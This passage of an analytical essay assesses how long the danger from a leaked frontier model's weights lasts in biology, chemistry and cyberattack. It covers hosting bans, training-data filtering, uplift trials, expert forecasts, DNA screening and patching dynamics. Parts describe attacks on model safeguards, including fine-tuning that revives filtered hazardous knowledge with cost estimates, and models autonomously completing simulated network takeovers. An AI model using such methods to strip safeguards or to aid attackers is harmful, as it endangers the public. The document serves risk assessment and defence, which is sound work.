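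Cloud companies would also struggle to spot a leaked model. They often rent out processors without inspecting what the customer does with them, and a customer running a stolen model looks much like one running any other large model. A government could require cloud companies to check customers' identities, but that would deter only people who rent under their own names.

Hosting rules are more useful against companies that openly sell access to a model. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described reports in 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. A ban on hosting one stolen model should meet less opposition, because respectable companies have little reason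 to defend a model its owner never meant to release.

Enforcing such a ban abroad would be as hard as enforcing a ban on Chinese models. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to a company running a model on its own servers, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. Leading Chinese models can be hosted anywhere in the world, as the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out, and so can any model with public weights. A modified copy also has a new name and slightly different weights, so a host may not recognise it.

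Just Security, an online forum on national security law, published a broader version of this objection, arguing that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when capability spreads through open-weight releases and the communities that fine-tune them. The argument concerned competition with China, where the aim is to stay ahead of a whole country. Against a criminal group, a delay of a few years could be worth having because defenders could use it to prepare.

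Chip controls become much less effective as hardware improves. To stop people from running a model that once needed a server, a government would have to keep tightening limits on ordinary computers, and those limits would soon affect other users. Some researchers are working on locks that stay with the weights, for example by encrypting them so that only approved chips can run them. A thief who got only the encrypted files could not run the model. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated these methods at the scale of a frontier model, and Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks to help with safety only in niche cases.

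### Models that never learned the dangerous material

A developer can lower the floor in a particular subject by leaving hazardous text out of the training data. Fine-tuning can easily bring back knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but much more of it is needed to teach a model a subject it never learned.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two, about 8 per cent of the main training data. Their strictest filter deleted all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small language model to pick out harmless flagged documents and keep them in the last stage of training. They tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to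 biological weapons. The filtered models did far worse on these than a model trained on the unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid one of the added safeguards, did not revive the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

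The attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, so at $3 per processor-hour it would cost only about $100. Attacking a trillion-parameter model might cost $15,000 if the price rose in proportion to size, which a professional team could easily afford. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many and that an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They think the training text may be harder to get than the computing power. The questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create and were a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. But one group could assemble a dangerous collection and share it, and other attackers would not have to pay for it again.

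Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information that someone gives it at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant summary first. One of the added safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the summaries. An attacker could give a leaked model similar information by connecting it to a search engine or a folder of papers.

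How much this weakens the defence depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who can search for the dangerous text can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That seems too optimistic for novices, who might not understand the papers or know which ones to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than beginners, and suspect that models with more knowledge of a subject also search it better. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one, even with the same search engine. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

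The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* used small models that were not competitive even for their size, and multiple-choice tests are weak evidence about laboratory work. OpenAI cut the share of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. This doesn't contradict the result from *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it, but it suggests that a partial filter may achieve nothing. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers need much of the same knowledge as defenders.

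To limit the harm from a leak, a developer has to filter the training data before it knows whether the model will leak. Companies that keep their weights private have less reason to filter, because they can block dangerous requests on their own servers and many paying customers want a model that knows biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could serve those customers with a filtered model by keeping the sensitive knowledge in a separate database, which the model could access only for trusted users. A thief who copied only the weights would then have to steal the database too or find the information elsewhere.

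## How lasting the danger is for biological and chemical weapons

Defenders can repair software to raise T, the level of help that a harmful task requires. They have much less room to do so in biology, which makes biological weapons the strongest case for a permanent floor. Defenders can't patch human bodies as quickly as software, and a virus that spreads easily between people will have much the same biology in twenty years, so what a 2026 model can correctly explain about it will still be correct in 2046.

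Vaccination comes closest to a repair, but each vaccine protects against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and developing a new one takes months at best. Populations can also lose protection. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

A single successful attack could also do very great harm, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Anthrax, by contrast, hardly ever passes from person to person, and letters containing it sent through the US mail in 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. Even so, 32,000 people had to take preventive antibiotics and decontaminating the postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The worry about a permanent floor mostly concerns pathogens that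 could cause an epidemic.

T can also fall. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in 2026. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. If machines take over more of the practical work, a leaked model that falls just short of T today could pass it later without a change to its weights. Companies that run such laboratories can turn customers away, so this danger depends on who ends up owning the machines.

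Chemical weapons share only some of these features. People are as vulnerable to poison gas as they were a century ago, and the chemistry doesn't go out of date. But a poison doesn't reproduce, so the number of deaths depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. It had also tried biological agents, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. A leak could permanently raise the yearly chance of a chemical attack, but the worst case would be much smaller than an epidemic. There is also less evidence about chemical weapons, because the largest laboratory trial and the main expert surveys cover only biology.

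### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success that a model brings, comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A random 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

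Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. Their only training was in safety, plus a short course on using language models. They received a list of goals and had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from an inventory. The tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main outcome was finishing three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

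Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished all three, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making people anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

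Other results lean towards a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

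The trial left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon: finding a laboratory, buying materials without attracting attention and joining the separate tasks into one project. Success in the trial would not have made anyone a capable attacker. But participants had only eight weeks, and someone with a leaked model could practise for years. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their estimate as a worst case.

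The trial is also far larger than earlier studies. Previous hands-on studies, including one that Anthropic published in 2025, either had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time. Most other public studies with human participants asked them to plan experiments on paper or look up information.

### What 2026 models change

Results from written tests are much more worrying than those from the trial. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why a virology experiment has gone wrong and what to do next. About three dozen experts who took portions of it averaged 22 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026. The latest models at that time scored 55 to 61 per cent.

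Novices who used models on the test scored only 28 per cent, about half what the models scored alone. Scale AI, whose researchers ran the study, reports more broadly that the best model working alone often outperformed novices using models. A novice may leave out an important detail, or reject a correct answer because a wrong one sounds better. Part of this gap could close as people get more practice with the tools, even if the models don't improve.

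The models in the trial were also more than a year behind those of late 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out how much of the failure was due to the models. They looked at how participants chose the right pieces and the right way to join them, a step in the DNA task that people do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

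By the new count, only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 had started from a correct design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that wrong advice, which better models can fix, caused much of the failure that observers had blamed on poor lab skills.

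Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This remains a prediction until someone runs one, because better advice may not help more novices succeed at hands-on work. The mid-2025 trial therefore can't establish how much uplift a model leaked in 2026 would give. It is better evidence about a leak of the models tested in it, though newer tools would improve even those.

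Current models still have clear weaknesses in laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, built 20 tasks from the real records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, the model must choose the next experiment at a point where the scientists had to make that choice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but seldom picked the right next step, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. The tasks are hard research decisions, so a low score doesn't mean that a model would fail to guide a beginner through a well-documented procedure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks, partly because existing tests may miss the ambiguous results that scientists see every day.

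Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Those precautions mainly concern novices and known pathogens, while the evidence on new pathogens comes from work by experts. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, and the researchers had the skill and equipment to build and test them. The work is an advance in design, but it is little evidence of what a novice could do with a leaked chatbot.

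### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The available estimates of yearly epidemic risk are judgements, since nobody can run an experiment on how often epidemics start. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

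Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts' later behaviour and the trial both count against taking 1.5 per cent as their figure for the present. The AI group in the trial had access to models including o3 and did no better on the main outcome. A high score on the test was evidently a poorer guide to practical uplift than the experts had assumed.

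The institute then asked a different panel to predict the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, which is surprising if practical experience teaches people how hard the work is for beginners.

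This panel made its first forecasts long after o3 had passed the test, but before it saw the results. Its median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent then and 0.2 per cent after it saw them. Its definition of a disaster was slightly wider because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. In the first round, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. Seeing the results and each other's forecasts brought their estimates closer together.

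Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial would change the estimate. If 25 per cent of an AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of an internet group, the median risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double the forecast risk. This may be partly because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which a novice with a chatbot doesn't affect. Governments and trained scientists can also cause epidemics without a model's help.

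*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, looks only at lone attackers. It combines historical cases with expert estimates. Suppose AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. In the report's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives

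12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

Most years would have no attack, and the average comes almost entirely from rare, very large attacks. The scenario assumes much more uplift than Hong and colleagues measured, so 12,000 is not an estimate of what existing models cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the first panel to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert then put the risk at 1.25 per cent a year, but at only 0.4 per cent if governments and companies adopted two sets of protections: mandatory screening of DNA orders, and a requirement that the most capable models stay closed and have strong safeguards against users who try to trick them. A leak of a model that could give non-experts this ability would undo the second set, at least for that model. Screening would remain, so the risk would presumably lie between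 0.4 and 1.25 per cent.

### The hands-on skill objection

Sceptics argue that the main obstacle to a biological weapon is practical skill, which no text can supply. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Much of the difficulty is working out why a delicate experiment failed. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge because it is hard to write down and people mostly learn it by doing. If the sceptics are right, T is so high for anyone without training that leaking even a very knowledgeable model adds little to the danger.

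The companies' tests don't answer this well. A model can get top scores on every question-and-answer test without helping anyone set up a working laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that existing evaluations arguably miss the physical bottlenecks sceptics have in mind, and that companies disclose too little about many of their tests for outsiders to judge them.

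In reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) groups skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Running a procedure reliably and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Adapting a method to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't need it. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year.

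Their division of skills is more useful than treating practical knowledge as a single barrier, and the trial partly supports it. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected, but only about one in fifteen finished all three core tasks. Students also learn with teachers, working equipment and colleagues who notice their mistakes, and a lone attacker would lack most of these. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills, which is hard for outsiders to check because nobody should publish the evidence in detail.

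Much of the worrying evidence also comes from one organisation. SecureBio developed the virology test, helped to establish that o3 had matched the experts on it, co-wrote the reanalysis of the trial and published the reply to the sceptics. The findings are therefore less independent than they look, though this doesn't make them wrong, and few other groups have the expertise to do the work.

A second objection is that very few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do rarely have the ability. Past cases support this objection. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an American army laboratory, who died before any trial. If he was responsible, he already had the training that a model would offer. Aum Shinrikyo also had scientists, and its biological efforts still failed.

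But a leaked model can still increase the danger when few people want to carry out an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in the world wanted to cause an epidemic and 1 per cent of them were able to. If a leaked model raised that share to 3 per cent, the number of capable attackers would triple from one to three. If 1,000 people wanted to, it would also triple, from 10 to 30. Safety now depends on skill and murderous intent seldom occurring in the same person, and a model that supplies skill weakens that protection. The leaked model also stays available to people who form the intention decades later.

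The strength of the objection therefore depends on the skill a project needs and how much of it a model can supply. The 2025 trial measured how much one set of models could supply. Hands-on difficulty probably keeps the risk from leaked models of that generation low, but it is less reassuring about later models, and even less so if laboratory work becomes more automated.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

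A developer can lower C in advance by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, but after a leak the remaining defences lie outside the model. The most developed is DNA synthesis screening. Scientists routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies, and a company that screens compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Screening raises T because an attacker who knows exactly what to order still has to get the order past the supplier, whether that knowledge came from a leaked model, an open model or a library.

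Screening of synthetic DNA orders has mostly been voluntary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a binding policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 for part of the American market. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders, and screen all orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, has verified. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. These machines must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions.

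Violators can be excluded from federal funding for up to five years, but the policy takes full effect only in October 2027. It doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and these are the buyers who matter most for the risk of a lone attacker. Suppliers may screen everyone, but they don't have to, and a supplier with only private customers saves money by not screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the screening requirement to the whole market, but neither had passed as of mid-November.

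Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually broad political support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in asking for legislation. Screening appeals to AI companies partly because other firms pay most of the cost.

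Outside the United States, the UK published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which then needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. This pressure would work best on large exporters and hardly at all on small companies that sell only at home. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers and argues that a single lax supplier could become a loophole for everyone.

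*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, which helped to fund the novice trial. By then, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these figures are treated as probabilities, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would be caught 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of the time. A well-informed attacker would do better by finding a supplier that doesn't screen, so another target is to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers those are. Repeated attempts are also risky, because each failed order may be reported to the police.

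Screening software can be patched, unlike the human body. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 showed that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade screening in computer tests. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had issued fixes before it appeared. Defenders can keep raising T, but only while someone pays for the work. The new American policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding, and a later administration can revise the policy.

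### Limiting an outbreak that has already started

Other defences reduce deaths without changing T. They also work against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so governments have good reasons to pay for them even if no dangerous model ever leaks.

Early detection matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak fifteen days sooner means health authorities face one eighth as many cases when they begin to respond. Testing sewage or samples from travellers for unfamiliar genetic material can reveal a pathogen before doctors notice an unusual pattern of illness. But an attacker might start outbreaks in several places at once, and a disease that spreads before symptoms appear leaves less time to respond.

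Vaccines take months to arrive. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extremely fast by earlier standards. Several governments and health organisations now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every five days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, a millionfold increase. Real outbreaks slow down well before that as people change their behaviour and gain immunity, but cases can still grow too quickly for a fast vaccine to be the only plan.

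Protective equipment can cover part of the gap. A good respirator filters particles from the air whatever pathogen they carry, so a government can buy it years before anyone knows what the next threat will be. Enough respirators for the people who run hospitals, power stations and food supplies could prevent an epidemic from also shutting down essential services. Respirators help less against diseases that don't spread through the air, and they don't protect workers who don't yet know they are at risk.

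All of these defences need continuing effort. Stored masks deteriorate, laboratories that test sewage need staff, and vaccine factories need orders between emergencies. A leaked model remains available as long as someone keeps a copy. If governments build up their defences after a leak and then let them lapse during quiet years, the danger can return to its earlier level without any new advance in AI.

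## How lasting the danger is for cyberattack

A leaked model stays as good at finding software flaws as it was when it leaked, but the software changes. Defenders can run the same model, or a better one, on their own programs and fix what it finds. Each fix raises T, the help an attack needs, on every machine that receives it, so a leaked model should become much less useful for hacking over time. It will still have some use, because many people never install the fixes, developers keep writing flawed software, and some attacks don't need a software flaw.

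A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The program's maker fixes the flaw by publishing a patch, a corrected version that users must install. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the maker doesn't yet know about it.

### What a leaked 2026 model could do

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 10 million tokens per attempt, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, from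 February 2026, completed 9.8.

In April 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22. A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts, and in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten. Open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones in hacking, so a leak of any of these three models would have raised the capability floor.

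Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens took models up to 59 per cent further and required no extra skill from the person running them. Someone with a leaked model could therefore get more out of it as computing power becomes cheaper.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended company networks once it had some access to them, but could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The simulation also has the same flaws every time, so a model leaked in 2026 could still take it over in 2036, but by then a real company might have replaced most of its software.

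### From discovery to repair

The leak of EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, shows how much harm a known flaw can do after the software's maker has fixed it. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Meanwhile, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained a collection of the agency's tools.

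Microsoft patched the Windows flaw behind the EternalBlue exploit on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. On 27 June, 105 days after the patch, the NotPetya attack combined the same exploit with stolen passwords and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion.

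Installing the patch for EternalBlue protected a computer from it permanently, because the exploit used only one flaw. A leaked model can look for other flaws, so a single patch doesn't give a computer the same lasting protection from the model.

A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI makes this faster. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is easier than finding a new flaw, so a leaked model may still be able to write these exploits long after better models have found most of the flaws it could discover by itself.

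### How long flaws last

The main historical evidence on undiscovered flaws is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which uses data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

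If the chance of losing a flaw were the same every year, an average of 6.9 years would imply a rate of about 1 ÷ 6.9, or 14 per cent a year. The share of flaws still usable after t years would then be

e^(−t/6.9).

The formula gives 25 per cent after 9.6 years, almost exactly what Ablon and Bogart observed. It slightly overestimates survival in the early years.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders discover and disclose only about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. Experts searching the same software evidently usually found different flaws, so a defender who fixed every flaw they found would have left most of an attacker's stockpile intact. The data came from one group, which presumably kept flaws it expected to be useful, so the rate for all flaws may differ.

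These lifetimes come from a time when finding a useful flaw required scarce human experts. Widespread searching with AI should shorten them. If defenders and attackers use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first.

Installing patches takes longer than writing them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* studied flaws that the US government's cybersecurity agency had listed as already under attack. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after patches became available, and about 8 per cent were still open after a year. If organisations had kept halving the number every 55 days, only about 1 per cent would have remained. The difference comes from systems whose owners patch very slowly or not at all, and an old leaked model stays useful to attackers longest against these systems.

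Verizon's 2025 report covered devices on the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access servers, which attackers can reach directly from the internet. Organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws in these devices during the year, and the median fix took 32 days. Attackers are often faster. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those exploited in 2023. Some delay in patching is reasonable, because an update can break other software and a hospital or factory may have to stop work to install it.

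### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing let selected organisations use Mythos Preview early, to give defenders a head start. Its first participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Before the launch, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

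When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. In a progress report in late May, the company said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also searched free software on its own and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

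Anthropic counted these flaws itself, and the 75 fixes after a few weeks are a poor guide to how many there would be after a year. Even so, AI appears to have made finding flaws much faster than repairing them. Mozilla, which has a paid team and one main product, patched the 271 Firefox flaws quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may take months.

AI can also write patches. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 61 per cent. The average cost was about $152 per task. Outside the competition, maintainers still have to check that a patch doesn't break anything, and their customers still have to install it.

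Defenders lose their head start if the model leaks before they have used it. This could happen if a thief takes the weights during internal testing, because the developer's first users are seldom the people who maintain the world's software. Even the Glasswing participants may not have been the only ones with the model, because the group that gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview reportedly had it from the day of the announcement.

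A public leak would give the model to defenders too, including small companies that weren't invited to Glasswing. Security firms could run it on common software and report the flaws they find, and the most obvious ones would probably be fixed within months. In biology, defenders gain much less from having the attacker's model.

### When more capability favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the growth often helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling. When two small armies face each other along a long border, for example, the defender has to leave gaps. If both armies keep growing, the defender can eventually cover the whole border, and extra attackers gain less. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to searches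 for software flaws.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. If their searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is

100 × p × (1 − p).

This is 9 when p is 10 per cent, rises to 25 when p is 50 per cent, and falls back to 9 when p is 90 per cent. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that.

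After a leak, the attacker may be stuck with an old model while defenders keep getting better ones. Suppose the leaked model finds 30 per cent of the flaws. Defenders find a share d and publish a patch for each one, but any given machine has a chance u of lacking any given patch. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use on that machine is

30 × [(1 − d) + d × u].

| Share of flaws defenders find, d | Usable flaws if every machine has every patch | Usable flaws if one patch in five is missing |
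|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 22.8 |
| 60% | 12 | 15.6 |
| 90% | 3 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 |

When defenders find 90 per cent of the flaws, they have already written fixes for 5.4 of the 8.4 that are still usable. Installing fixes faster would then do more good than improving the search.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Defenders who run the leaked model themselves would find many of the same flaws as the attacker, so the true numbers could be lower. But new software keeps adding flaws, and better tools could raise the attacker's 30 per cent. An attacker may also need only one usable flaw, so cutting the number from 21 to 3 might not keep a determined attacker out. It would help more against criminals who attack thousands of companies and move on when an attack is difficult. Defenders can also limit the damage after a break-in, for example by dividing a network so that an intruder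 can't move freely between its parts.

### Old equipment, new code and fraud

Some machines will never get a patch because nobody maintains their software. Ablon and Bogart called flaws in such products "immortal". Factory controllers, medical scanners and home routers often stay in use for years after their makers stop supporting them. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when roughly four in ten Windows computers still ran it. Supported systems can also contain old flaws that go unnoticed. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small logging program built into thousands of other products. A US government review board concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, partly because many organisations didn't know they had Log4j.

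A leaked model endangers these systems for about as long as the equipment is in use. Owners can reduce the danger by disconnecting a machine from the internet or replacing it, but the organisations with the oldest equipment often have the least money.

New software gives the leaked model more flaws to find. The model should find few in code that developers have checked with tools at least as good, but many developers won't do this. AI may also increase the amount of insecure code, since people who can't judge a program's security can now use it to produce one. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks and found known kinds of security flaw in 45 per cent of the results. Newer models may do better, and a developer can ask a model to check the code it wrote. A model leaked in 2026 could still be useful to attackers in 2036 against a small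 business whose website nobody has tested for flaws.

Fraud depends on deceiving people, and a person who learns to spot one trick can fall for another. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Fully automated AI emails got 54 per cent of recipients to click a link, the same as emails by human experts, against 12 per cent for ordinary spam. Passkeys, a technical defence that replaces passwords with a secret stored on a person's device, won't log in to a fake website, but they don't stop someone from talking a victim into sending money.

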